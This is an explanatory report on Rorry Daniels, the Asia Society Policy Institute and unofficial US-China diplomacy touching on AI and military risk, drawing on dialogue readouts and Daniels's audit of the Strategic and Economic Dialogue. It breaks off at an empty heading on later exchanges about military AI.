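# Rorry Daniels, the Asia Society Policy Institute and unofficial US-China talks on AI and military risk

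## Rorry Daniels, her institute and how unofficial diplomacy works

Rorry Daniels is a specialist in unofficial diplomacy in Asia who became managing director of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank in New York. The institute's parent body, the Asia Society, holds talks with the Chinese Communist Party, and public sources show that AI is on the agenda. There is no known published report from an institute dialogue on military AI, and no public source shows that Daniels has taken part in the Society's talks with the party.

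The American and Chinese armed forces are both bringing AI into weapons, surveillance and decision-support systems (software that gathers and ranks information or options for a commander, who still decides). Diplomats and scholars worry that a clash could escalate into a more serious one, whether or not either side intends it. If a system misinterprets a radar track, or one side misinterprets what the other side's system has done, the officers on duty may have only minutes to work out what happened. The two governments can discuss these risks directly, but official contact between them has been limited for years and breaks off easily, so people who hold no government office have carried on some of the discussion.

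### Official, unofficial and mixed talks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks, using terms that Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, introduced in 1981. Track I is official diplomacy between governments. Track II brings together private experts and former officials, who cannot make commitments for their governments. Track 1.5, a later term, refers to meetings between private experts and serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity.

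Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 was Track I at its highest level. The agenda included trade, Taiwan, the war in Iran and AI (Asia Society Policy Institute, 2026). Leaders can bind their states, so the wording matters a great deal. Each side normally publishes its own readout, a short public statement about a closed meeting, and the two may differ. Trump told the press that Xi had committed to buying 200 aircraft, but Beijing had not yet confirmed this when Wendy Cutler, the institute's senior vice president, wrote up the trade results on 15 May.

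Three days before that summit opened, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York non-profit, ran a US-China conference that it labels Track II. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) lists twenty participants. Nine are NCAFP staff or trustees, including Susan Thornton, a former acting assistant secretary of state. Four came from institutions in China: the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Center for China and Globalization, and Tsinghua and Nanjing universities. The others were from American think tanks, a consultancy and Yale, plus two analysts from the Congressional Research Service. Those two work for the US legislature, so their presence might not fit a strict definition of Track II, but in practice the organiser chooses the label.

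Some of these meetings belong to long-running series. SAIF's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026) describes the thirtieth round of a dialogue that began in 2010. Tu Guangshao, a former executive vice mayor of Shanghai, led the Chinese side in April 2026, and Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, led the American side. Former officials usually lead these delegations because they understand the thinking in their old ministries and can still reach people in government.

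A one-day meeting at National Taiwan University in Taipei on 18 March 2026 is a good example of Track 1.5 diplomacy. According to APF Canada's *Canada-Taiwan Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026), the hosts were Taiwan's foreign ministry, the Canadian Trade Office in Taipei, two universities and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Canada has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so a meeting between ministries would raise the question of recognition. Meeting at a university lets officials hear each other's views while raising that question less.

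A meeting in June 2026 shows how unofficial talks can work. The NCAFP gathered experts from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The Fragile Stability of Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations*, recount one attempt at a bargain. Mainland participants suggested that Taiwan's governing party could build confidence by making a symbolic move on its charter or on a resolution it passed in 2007. The Taiwan participants answered that this would be difficult in a democracy and would at least require a reciprocal step, which the mainland participants thought would also be difficult. They reached no agreement, but each side learned more about what the other would want in return, and no government had made or rejected an offer.

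A more modest, and probably more common, use of unofficial talks is to correct misreadings. At the previous year's session, mainland participants complained that American troops were stationed in Taiwan in violation of past US-China communiqués. According to Thornton and Sparkman (2025) in *Conflict Prevention in the Taiwan Strait*, the American experts replied that these were short training missions, not deployed troops, though it is unclear whether this reassured anyone in Beijing.

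People will talk like this only if nobody can quote them by name afterwards. NCAFP's *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security’s Track II Dialogues* (2026), a recap of the May meetings, gives the ground rule as the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The NCAFP publishes who attended, but its reports attribute remarks only to "one participant" or "Mainland participants". The protection matters most to people who risk the most at home by taking part. Thornton and Sparkman note that Beijing has offered rewards for the apprehension of influencers it accuses of promoting separatism, and they find both Beijing and Taipei intolerant of exchanges with the other side. One participant in 2025 put the number of Taiwanese reportedly detained in China at over 100. Chinese scholars also take a risk if they depart from the official line in front of Americans.

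Ideas from these meetings reach governments informally. Participants brief officials they know, and the organisers write recommendations. The NCAFP's 2025 report has separate requests for Washington, Beijing and Taipei, including a high-level US-China channel so that neither side misinterprets signals about Taiwan. Participants may also move into government jobs later. The NCAFP runs a programme for younger scholars whom it expects to influence policy planning in the future, and it often brings them into its senior meetings afterwards. Very occasionally, unofficial talks become official. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of unofficial contacts that a Norwegian scholar started and the governments then took over.

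Oslo is famous partly because so few cases are that clear. NCAFP credits its Asia forum with talks that led to the semi-official channel between Taipei and Beijing, and with having "jump started" the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. These are NCAFP's claims about its own importance, and it offers no documents to support them. Influence is hard to establish even when the dates are known, as the May 2026 meeting shows. The participants favoured stabilising the relationship, and days later the two leaders adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability". Thornton and Sparkman write that the summit's outcomes reflected "the concerns and advocacy" of the people at their conference. Perhaps they did, but the participants may have predicted the outcome without causing it. Three days is very little time to alter a summit, and on 12 May Cutler and her colleague Daniel Russel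 were already telling the institute's readers to expect "stabilization, not resolution".

The rules that make the talks possible also limit what is published about them. The host of the Shanghai economic dialogue published a notice nearly five weeks later, describing the discussions as off the record. The NCAFP is more forthcoming, with several pages on each meeting, but according to the same footnote in all three of its reports, the text reflects the authors' own notes and "is not a consensus document". So when Thornton and Sparkman write that participants agreed on something, readers have two people's account of a day's conversation and cannot check it. Publicity can also end a channel, because a government that is happy to listen privately may have to disown the contact once newspapers describe it. Even the experts at the 2025 cross-Strait session evidently did not know whether Beijing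 and Taipei were already using a discreet line of communication. They hoped so, and urged the two sides to set one up if not.

If a person or institute hasn't publicly mentioned a conversation, that is weak evidence that it never took place and no evidence that it did.

### Daniels's career and present position

Daniels came to the institute from the NCAFP. Wilson Center's *Rorry Daniels*, an undated speaker profile, lists her as associate project director of the Forum on Asia-Pacific Security, the NCAFP programme that Thornton now directs and that ran the May and June 2026 meetings. According to the biography in Asia Society's *Gen A* (2023), an invitation to a round table with her, she managed the NCAFP's Track II and research work on Asian security, particularly relations across the Taiwan Strait, US-China relations and the North Korean nuclear programme. She also audited the US-China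 Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a former series of official talks. She has a master's degree in international relations from New York University, speaks Mandarin, and belongs to two American membership bodies for specialists, the National Committee on North Korea and a similar one for US-China relations.

None of these biographies describes the daily work of managing a Track II portfolio. Emily Sparkman's later career at the same forum gives some idea. She was its senior program manager when she co-wrote the 2025 report, and its deputy director a year later when she co-wrote the 2026 ones. If Daniels's work was similar, she would have spent much of those years in private meetings, taking notes on what Chinese, Taiwanese and American experts would and would not accept.

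By 2023 she was managing director of the institute, where she oversaw strategy and operations for its projects on security, climate change and trade, and a senior fellow at its Center for China Analysis. The Society's biography puts her Track II work in the past, at the NCAFP, and does not credit her with running unofficial talks for the institute. That does not rule it out, since "projects on security" could cover a great deal. But her documented experience of Track II belongs to her previous employer. (Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who writes on military AI, is a different person.)

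It is unclear whether she still holds the post. She also hosted the institute's podcast, *Asia Inside Out*, and the newest entry in its episode list, a conversation with Cutler and Russel about the United States and China, is billed as "her final episode". The entry is undated but appears above an episode from 9 February 2026, so it came out after that, and it still calls her managing director. A host's final episode often means that she is leaving the organization, but she may only be giving up the podcast.

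Other organisations continued to list her under the old title. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Rorry Daniels* still listed her as managing director and podcast host in May 2026, and the National Committee on North Korea's *Rorry Daniels* listed her as managing director in August. Neither profile is dated, and the second is poor evidence for 2026 because it appears not to have been revised for years. Its text is almost word for word the Society's 2023 biography. Both describe her study of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue as her "most recent research project", although she was already discussing that study on a podcast in September 2021.

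She also has no byline on the institute's commentary before and after the Beijing summit, a subject in her field. This may mean she has left, but managing directors do not write everything. No dated announcement of her departure or of a successor has surfaced. The institute still presented her as managing director in an episode dated 22 January 2026 and in the undated final episode. Her position at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

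### The Society and the institute

The institute is part of the much larger Asia Society, which was founded in 1956 and has its headquarters in New York. The Society works from 16 locations, including cultural centres with galleries in Hong Kong and Houston and offices in cities from Mumbai to Zurich. It lists its fields as policy, business, technology, sustainability, arts and culture, and education (Asia Society, 2026). Much of its work is unrelated to security or China.

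The Asia Society Policy Institute does the policy work and describes itself as having "a problem-solving mandate" for the major policy challenges of the Asia-Pacific. The public mostly sees its analysis: reports, a newsletter, the podcast and expert comment on events such as the Beijing summit. The Center for China Analysis, created in 2022, is part of the institute. Many people in the field shorten the institute's name to ASPI, which causes confusion because the unrelated Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Canberra uses the same initials and also writes about China and technology.

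Kevin Rudd links the Asia Society, the institute and the China center. He speaks Mandarin, began as an Australian diplomat in Beijing and was twice prime minister of Australia. He was the institute's first president, from 2015 to 2023, led the Society from 2021 to 2023 and founded the China center. He then became Australia's ambassador in Washington. On 12 January 2026 the Society announced that he would return on 31 March as its president and chief executive and as president of the institute, with a leading role in the China center. His predecessor at the Society, Kyung-wha Kang, had left the previous October to become South Korea's ambassador to the United States. These moves give some idea of how close a private organisation of this kind can be to governments.

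Because one man heads both bodies, outsiders may find it hard to tell which one he is speaking for. The distinction still matters for the record on AI, because it is the Society that co-hosts the recurring talks with the International Department, the organ of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee that deals with foreign parties and organisations.

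## What the Asia Society's talks with China disclosed about AI

The Asia Society and the International Department have met at least four times since October 2023 in what both call a Track 1.5 dialogue. The public accounts of two of those meetings, in June 2024 and August 2026, name AI as a field in which the two countries could cooperate. On the eve of the 2026 meeting, according to Chinese state media, the American delegates also spoke of guarding against AI risks. None of the known readouts mentions weapons, command systems or escalation.

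Nearly all of this information comes from the Chinese side. The Society's only known readout covers a roundtable in January 2024. The International Department issues a release, the state news agency Xinhua carries an account in English, and other state outlets reprint it or build on it. If the same sentence about AI appears on several news sites, it probably comes from a single source.

### The online launch and the New York roundtable

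The dialogue began online on Thursday 19 October 2023. Cai, in *Chinese Communist Party’s diplomatic arm in ‘candid and constructive’ meeting*, relayed what Xinhua had put out: the two sides talked about improving communication and cooperation and about managing conflicts and differences. Xinhua did not elaborate, and nothing in the report refers to technology or AI. (Cai gives only the weekday. The date follows from a bulletin by ICAS (2023), a Washington think tank, which lists the article under 20 October.)

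The two sides may have met simply to talk. Top-level contact had largely stopped since February, when the United States shot down an alleged Chinese spy balloon. The International Department, which usually handles Beijing's dealings with North Korea, was taking on more of its relations with the United States. Its head, Liu Jianchao, had met the US ambassador in April.

On 8 January 2024 Liu took a delegation of party and government officials to the Society's headquarters in New York for a closed roundtable. The Asia Society (2024) published two paragraphs about it the next day. The subjects were "geopolitics, politics, economics, technology, and cultural exchanges", and both sides reaffirmed that they would continue the talks. "Technology" might have included AI, but it might equally have meant American export controls on computer chips, a source of tension at the time, so the statement is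 not evidence that anyone discussed AI.

The International Department issued its own statement. According to Chen's *Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao pledges stronger ties with US*, Liu called for practical cooperation in fields such as economy and trade. Technology does not come up. This is the only one of the four meetings with both an American and a Chinese text to compare, and the two have little in common. The Society listed topics and attributed no opinion to anybody. The department set out Liu's position at some length and also attributed to the Society the view that the two sides could "gradually remove obstacles" in the relationship. Beijing often asks Washington to remove obstacles. The Society may well have said something similar, but its own statement contains nothing of the kind, which is a reason for care with later Chinese accounts of what "the US side" thinks.

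### June 2024: AI enters the list

The organisers did not number the New York roundtable, so the meeting in Beijing on 13 June 2024 was officially the second dialogue. Its theme, "sharing perspectives and finding solutions on key and urgent issues", was too broad to show what was discussed. About 30 people attended.

Xinhua's report on the June 2024 meeting is the first to mention AI by name. It lists AI last among five areas where the two sides should deepen cooperation, after economy, trade, climate change and health. A separate sentence says both sides recognised a need to "strengthen risk management", but this refers to the general risk of two powers mishandling their differences rather than to AI specifically. CGTN's *China-U.S. Track 1.5 Dialogue agrees to step up talks, avoid conflicts* (2024) has much the same text, credited to Xinhua, and adds nothing on AI.

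Zhang Tengjun, a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, suggested why AI might be grouped with climate change and health. He told Zhou (2024), in *Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue*, that all three were "less politically sensitive" and involved fewer structural conflicts. That is a surprising description of AI in 2024, when Washington was restricting China's access to the most advanced chips. He presumably meant the parts of AI that, like public health, present both countries with a common problem. If so, AI was on the list because the organisers could treat it as politically safe, and military AI would not qualify. But Zhang was commenting for a newspaper, and there is no evidence that he attended the talks.

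Zhou notes that the two governments had also held their first official talks on AI by then. The unofficial meeting was following official policy when it endorsed cooperation on AI, so the mention is less remarkable than it looks.

No full list of participants in the June 2024 dialogue has surfaced. State media named John Thornton, co-chair of the Society's board of trustees, who is the only publicly known participant on the American side. Chen Danmei (2024) reports in *Founding President Wang Jisi Attends the Second China-U.S. Track 1.5 Dialogue* that Liu Jianchao gave the keynote speech and that Wang Jisi, a senior scholar of international relations at Peking University, spoke "on relevant topics". Chen was Wang's research assistant and went with him.

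### August 2026: cooperation, and a word about risk

The third dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, more than two years after the second. By then, Liu Haixing headed the International Department. About 40 people took part. The theme joined "constructive strategic stability", the phrase Trump and Xi had adopted in May, to a call for practical cooperation between the two countries.

The meeting's theme could mislead readers who know arms control, where "strategic stability" has the narrow meaning that neither nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. Liu used the term much more loosely. According to Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, he wanted cooperation to anchor stability, competition to stay within bounds, and both countries to observe a bottom line of "no conflict and no confrontation". The theme is not evidence that anyone discussed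 nuclear forces or the software that supports them.

AI appears again among the areas in which participants call for exchanges and cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The others are economy and trade, people-to-people and cultural ties, subnational cooperation, healthcare and food security. Climate change, which was on the 2024 list, is no longer included. AI has stayed on the list through a change of American president and a change at the top of the International Department, so both hosts evidently still find it an acceptable subject. Liu himself may have given it less weight, since the fields that Feng reports him proposing in his speech include agriculture, tourism and law enforcement but not AI.

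Chinese state television made AI more prominent, but its coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. At midday on the 25th, Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) cited the broadcaster as saying that participants "will hold discussions" on political trust, trade, and cooperation in AI, science and technology. That evening, Feng attributed almost the same sentence to the broadcaster in the same newspaper, but in the past tense. The second version shows that, by the broadcaster's account, the meeting kept to its programme, but it adds no detail about what people said.

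The most interesting mention of AI comes from the previous day, when the American delegates met Wang Huning. Wang sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party, and chairs the national political advisory body. According to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026), the US side agreed that the two countries should, among other things, "guard against risks such as those posed by artificial intelligence". No other known readout connected with the dialogue presents AI as a danger.

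Xinhua mentions the risks only briefly and does not specify them. They could be anything from fraud to an AI-assisted cyberattack to a weapon that misidentifies its target. Wang's remarks, as Xinhua reports them, do not mention AI, so there is no sign of how he answered. There is also no American account to compare with the Chinese agency's summary of what the Americans said. The Americans probably did raise AI risk in some form, because Xinhua had no obvious reason to invent the point and concern about the subject was high in both capitals that summer.

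Thornton's delegation met Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, the same day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026) covers the meeting in three sentences and doesn't mention AI, though "cooperation in various fields" might include it. It places Kevin Rudd in Beijing with the delegation. Rudd heads the Society and is also president of the institute, but the ministry gave only his title at the Society.

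Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of Richard Nixon and a board member of the Richard Nixon Foundation, gave the only concrete example of what cooperation on AI might involve. China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There are many things with AI that we can agree on," and reports that he cited the need to prevent it from harming children. It is unclear whether he said this in the meeting or to a reporter outside it. Protecting children is one of the least controversial aims in AI policy, and neither government would have to disclose or give up any military capability to pursue it.

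China Daily names three other Americans. Thornton wanted the leaders' rapport to produce concrete results. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, talked about China's value to American companies. Craig Allen, his predecessor, warned against decoupling the two economies. Allen is also a nonresident senior fellow at the institute's Center for China Analysis, and he and Rudd are the only people the coverage connects with the institute. Allen's reported remarks were about trade and investment.

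No account of the four meetings names Rorry Daniels as a participant or organiser. She may still have attended, since the accounts give only half a dozen names for a gathering of 40.

### How much a readout can prove

The 2026 coverage gives a fair idea of who was qualified to speak about what. Xinhua describes the Chinese participants as coming from government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities, and the Americans as "strategic and business community figures". This fuller description puts officials only on the Chinese side, though Feng's opening line could suggest that both countries sent them. The meeting therefore seems to have been Track 1.5 for China and closer to Track II for the United States. Xinhua's phrase "the US side agrees" refers to the views of private citizens.

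The accounts do not mention anyone from either country's armed forces or defence ministry. "Relevant government departments" might include a defence ministry, and the strategic figures could include a retired officer. But the group does not seem to have been chosen to work out how a commander should treat a machine's warning of an attack. If participants discussed military AI, they more likely raised it as a general worry than as a technical matter.

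Readouts cannot settle the question, because the people who write them choose what to include. When the International Department lists AI, readers learn that the subject came up and that the department was willing to make that public, but not who raised it, how long it was discussed, or whether anyone objected. A host might also omit a sharp exchange about autonomous weapons to protect the channel, and readers could not tell from the readout that it had happened.

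Xinhua called the exchanges in both June 2024 and August 2026 "candid, in-depth and constructive". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) uses the same words for official consultations in September. In diplomatic usage "candid" often hints at disagreement, but because the same description is used each time, it doesn't show how the meetings differed.

The phrase "both sides agreed" may also mislead, because it suggests a negotiated text and neither host has published a joint statement. The English accounts of the June 2024 and August 2026 talks all come from Chinese outlets. It is unclear whether the Society approved the wording or first saw it in the news.

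Chinese commentators make larger claims for the channel. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told Feng that it lets participants convey "frontline assessments and feasible proposals" to decision-makers. He also spoke of reducing "strategic miscalculation" and of regular cooperation on AI safety, which is the closest the coverage comes to military risk. These were his own views, and neither phrase is in the readouts. Global Times reported that state television credited earlier meetings with "a range of concrete proposals", some on technology, but it did not name any.

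On the Chinese side, ideas from the dialogue could easily reach policymakers, since the International Department belongs to the party's central apparatus and officials attended. Whether anything reached Washington is unknown. Official AI talks followed in September, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) reports that by November the two governments were also working on an emergency channel for incidents. The governments had already agreed to hold AI talks after the May summit, three months before the delegates arrived in Beijing, so it is hard to credit the August dialogue with these developments.

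### Other exchanges with Chinese counterparts

No public source documents a separate Track II meeting on AI or military risk between the institute and a Chinese university or think tank. The Society held a public event in San Francisco on 9 July 2026 at which former American officials argued for the new official talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. She called dialogue a matter of American "self-preservation" because it shows where China is going with AI, what is failing, and where it is vulnerable, which the United States would need to know before it could exploit those weaknesses. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would hardly encourage a Chinese official to be open. Chow does not report that any Chinese counterpart took part in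 the event.

Kevin Rudd's *Media* lists many interviews, lectures and conversations with Western or Gulf figures in which he spoke about AI and US-China rivalry in 2026. It also lists a speech at Renmin University, but that speech was about the history of the idea of an Asia-Pacific community.

Talks held by another organization show that a Chinese host can disclose more when it wants to. A notice from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA, 2025) describes the third round of an unofficial US-China dialogue devoted entirely to AI, held by video in February 2025. CPIFA named eight people on its own side, including a former ambassador to Washington, a vice president of the technology company Baidu and an AI ethics researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also named the two American co-chairs, a former Microsoft executive and a former treasury secretary. It gave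 the topic as current risks in AI governance "and Proposed Recommendations" but did not publish the recommendations.

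## What Daniels and the institute have published on dialogue, AI and strategic risk

Daniels has published a fairly clear view of what makes talks with China work, but no known article or interview of hers applies it to military AI. Her view comes largely from an audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), an annual meeting of American and Chinese ministers that ran from 2009 to 2016. On AI, she has mostly interviewed other people. A colleague at the institute has written about AI as a possible source of escalation between the United States and China.

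### The audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue

The S&ED was large-scale Track I diplomacy and even included a dialogue about national parks. In The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED* (2021), a podcast transcript, Daniels explains that the Obama administration created it by merging an earlier economic dialogue run by the US Treasury with earlier talks on strategic questions below cabinet level. Susan Thornton, who worked on the S&ED at the State Department, remembered "probably a couple of hundred" Chinese officials flying in for a session in the United States.

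The process lapsed under the first Trump administration, and by 2021 many people in Washington thought it had been a waste of time. The NCAFP, where Daniels then worked, and the American Friends Service Committee joined four independent researchers to find out what had happened to the promises made in it.

Each round had ended with a fact sheet listing its outcomes. Daniels says the team collected more than 900 outcomes from 2010 to 2016 and gave six researchers about 150 each. According to NCAFP's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases*, the researchers identified any specific commitments in each outcome, judged whether these were measurable or only "subjectively measurable", checked whether public sources or interviews could verify them, and assessed progress. A new Chinese regulation or a signed agreement would count as evidence. A promise to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great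 Lakes region was much harder to grade, and Daniels said the team did the best it could. The researchers also interviewed officials, mostly at working level, from the State Department, the Treasury and other American agencies.

Jasper, who co-led the audit for the Friends committee, says in NCAFP's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021) that China kept "the vast majority" of its commitments. The announcement gives no percentage. It refers to "nearly 1,000 commitments", while Daniels counted more than 900 outcomes. These are different units, since one outcome might contain several commitments or only a statement of principle. Daniels acknowledged that in many areas the team could not find out whether a commitment had led to anything. The database is public, and she invited outsiders to correct it.

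The team reported progress in five areas: security cooperation, the economy after the 2008 crisis, transparency and intellectual property, public health, and climate and clean energy. Daniels credits a jointly funded clean energy centre with 44 significant research results between 2011 and 2015. The two countries also worked together to convert nuclear plants, first in China and then elsewhere, from highly enriched uranium to a grade unsuitable for weapons.

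The economic results are harder to credit to the talks. Jasper said on the podcast that China raised domestic consumption by about six percentage points. *Engaging China Can Produce Real Wins for America (and Avoid War)*, an article by the audit team in The National Interest, gives the change as "from 49-50 percent of GDP", which seems to mean one point and may be a misprint. The same article lists as a kept commitment that the United States cut deficit spending by almost two-thirds. But the United States had many domestic reasons to cut its deficit, and Jasper conceded that the research could show correlation but not causation.

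### Objections to the dialogue and to the audit

Daniels sorted the usual complaints about the S&ED into four groups. Critics said that nobody could make decisions at the meetings, that the agenda was too broad, that China promised only what it already planned to do, and that cooperation strengthened a rival.

She accepted part of the complaint about breadth, saying that almost every official the team interviewed thought there should be a way to end dialogues that had outlived their purpose. Jasper answered the third complaint by arguing that even if China would have acted anyway, the American participants helped shape what it did. He also pointed out that China moved away from American interests after the dialogue ended, but that comparison is weak because a trade war and a pandemic had intervened. The fourth complaint is mostly beyond the scope of the audit, because the researchers set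 out to count benefits and did not weigh them against the drawbacks of helping a competitor.

OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance, published a less favourable assessment nine months before the audit. Its *US-China* (2020) argues that critics were right to fault the formal economic dialogues for "consuming massive effort while producing modest results", but credits dialogue with building trust between individual officials, which helped in the 2008 crisis. Daniels makes much the same point about trust, so the disagreement is over whether the written commitments were worth the effort.

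The audit can't fully settle that, because a fact sheet records what the two sides agreed, and disputes they failed to resolve may be missing from the data. The auditors also had an interest in the result. Thornton oversaw an audit of a process she had helped to run, and the NCAFP itself organises talks with China. Its partner is a Quaker body that, according to American Friends Service Committee's *Researchers find engagement with China yielded significant benefits to the United States* (2021), promotes "a world free of violence". None of this makes the findings wrong, but it is a good reason to rely more on the individual entries, which readers can check, than on the headline finding.

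Such a check was overdue. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, had earlier asked the US trade representative to report more fully on how far China was carrying out its trade commitments, and the trade representative's office changed its reporting in 2014.

### What Daniels thinks makes talks work

Daniels emphasizes the relationships at least as much as the commitments. Officials who had met through the S&ED knew whom to call when something unexpected happened. Talking also showed American negotiators who wanted more flights between the two countries that the Chinese side saw the obstacles differently than they had assumed. Daniels said officials could then test how serious the obstacles were and look for ways around them, though she did not claim that China's view made them legitimate.

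Daniels recommends that governments sort the outcomes of dialogues by type, because nobody should expect the same progress from a statement of principle as from a new project. She also recommends that they regularly review the list of dialogues and end the unproductive ones. They should keep an up-to-date map of who is responsible for what on the other side, since the two governments' offices do not correspond one to one.

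Thornton gave an example of why such a map matters. American diplomats who wanted to discuss a conservation area in the Antarctic could not get a meeting, and eventually discovered that the Chinese coast guard had a say in the decision. They reached the right official only because the leadership had endorsed the S&ED.

In Responsible Statecraft's *The evidence is in* (2021), Jasper draws two further conditions from the audit. The first is support from the top, because Chinese working-level officials tend not to act without it. The second is a fixed annual schedule, which gives both bureaucracies a deadline. Daniels is not a named author of that article, but she described the S&ED in similar terms, as a marriage of top-down and bottom-up work.

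### What the audit would imply for military AI

Neither Daniels nor her co-researchers are known to have applied these lessons to military AI, so any application is an inference. The closest precedent in the audit is probably the work on satellites. When the S&ED began, the United States worried that an American and a Chinese satellite might collide, and its only means of warning China was a fax number. Daniels recalled that faxes to China often went unanswered. The officials involved eventually set up a real-time email link.

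A similar link for AI incidents would be useful for the same reasons. Neither side wants an accident, and an officer could report that a drone had malfunctioned without explaining how it worked. But while both sides can track a satellite, if an autonomous vessel rams a patrol boat, the other navy can't see whether the software failed or somebody gave an order, and it may not believe the explanation. It would be more likely to believe a contact it had dealt with for years, which is Daniels's argument for regular meetings before a crisis.

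Responsibilities would probably be harder to map for military AI than for climate or trade. Authority over a targeting system might belong to the command that uses it, the office that bought it or the institute that built it. An early round of talks could reasonably do little more than identify who is responsible for what. Daniels's advice on breadth also suggests starting with a few specific problems, such as incidents at sea, rather than AI as a whole.

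The main difficulty would be grading the results. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should be responsible for decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, this was a political declaration with no legal force, and both countries remain opaque about AI in their nuclear command systems. On Daniels's scheme it would be a statement of principle. Jasper thought such statements had some use in the S&ED, because senior Chinese officials could turn them into instructions for their staff. The auditors could look up a Chinese regulation or emissions data, but outsiders can't inspect nuclear command software, so the column for verification would stay empty.

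Late in the Obama years, the two governments agreed not to sponsor hacking for commercial gain. Thornton says Chinese intrusions of that kind then fell significantly, but she conceded that China had since stopped observing the principle, though without renouncing it. Her account suggests that an unverifiable norm might be followed at first and later ignored. A breach of a promise about nuclear command might also leave no trace until a crisis, whereas the victims of commercial hacking may notice it.

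Jasper's two conditions would not protect such a dialogue from politics either. The S&ED met both, but it ended after a new president took office.

### Her interviews on AI

Daniels conducts interviews about AI or digital governance in five of the 49 *Asia Inside Out* episodes listed by the Asia Society Policy Institute. The five episodes total almost four hours. She appears to have recorded them between mid-2024 and about the end of 2025, based on their place in the list.

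The first two form a series called "Digital Governance in the Age of AI". Daniels spoke to Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, and then to Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who heads work on anticipatory action and innovation at the university's policy research centre. Both conversations covered why digital governance matters and the UN's role in it. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, spoke next about how AI might help close the digital divide.

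The later two were about AI adoption in Asia. Wilson White, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, discussed the use of AI in the public sector. Leslie Teo, who leads AI products at the national programme AI Singapore, discussed how Singapore is shaping AI adoption and setting governance norms in Southeast Asia.

None of the five descriptions mentions armed forces, weapons or nuclear command. Each is only a sentence or two long and leaves out Daniels's questions and opinions, so military use may have come up in the conversations. But the guests' backgrounds suggest a different focus, since they were two UN scholars, a philanthropist, a company executive and a product director. Daniels also interviewed Zichen Wang of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, but the description of that episode refers only to "evolving" US-China relations.

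### Her writing on security

Daniels's own writing is mostly about diplomacy and regional security. *Missed and Mixed Messages in U.S.-China Relations* (Daniels, 2022) comes closest to addressing strategic risk. It reports on Track II talks that the NCAFP held in May 2022, where academics and policy specialists from both countries discussed how each side was misperceiving the other, including over Taiwan, and how economics might help with political and security disputes.

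War on the Rocks, an American national security website, lists four group commentaries that Daniels contributed to while at the institute, published between August 2023 and September 2025. They cover dismissals in China, elections in Taiwan, the US-China relationship and a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. The one on the US-China relationship, Meisel, Studeman and colleagues (2024), in *In Brief*, is the most likely to mention official contacts with Beijing. ChinaFile, an online magazine, lists her in two group discussions, one on the aftermath of Taiwan's January 2024 election and an older one on the pandemic and Chinese national security.

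No article or press comment by her on AI in nuclear command has surfaced, nor one devoted to US-China military hotlines.

### What her colleagues have written about AI

Lizzi C. Lee, a fellow on the Chinese economy at the Center for China Analysis, made the institute's most direct comment on AI and escalation in its newsletter on 15 May 2026, as the Beijing summit closed. She discussed a reported "AI best practices protocol" between the US and China, which she thought Beijing had its own reasons to want. Mythos, an advanced American AI model, had made Chinese experts more worried about cyberattacks on telecoms, supply chains and older industrial control systems. Chinese firms had no access to such models, which made the prospect of the models being used against China more alarming.

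Lee therefore saw "real urgency" in Beijing about containing escalation in a field where technical competition could turn into a security crisis. She was discussing cyber operations, though, not autonomous weapons or nuclear command. She also saw a conflict in China's position on chips, because its companies wanted advanced Nvidia hardware while its security establishment feared depending on it. Next, she would look for follow-up mechanisms, including test cases and channels that could "survive the election cycles", which the S&ED had failed to do.

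Wendy Cutler and Daniel Russel had been more cautious three days earlier. They listed AI risk management among the possible subjects for the summit but thought the governments had done little groundwork on most of them. They expected "mostly pledges and process" and included resumed military communications among the likely results, but did not connect those communications with AI.

The Asia Society takes no institutional position on policy and treats the views of its staff and fellows as their own, so Lee's reading of Beijing can't be taken as Daniels's view or institute policy. No institute paper devoted to Chinese military AI was found, though the institute publishes a great deal and one may exist.

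## What other US-China exchanges proposed on military AI and what governments adopted

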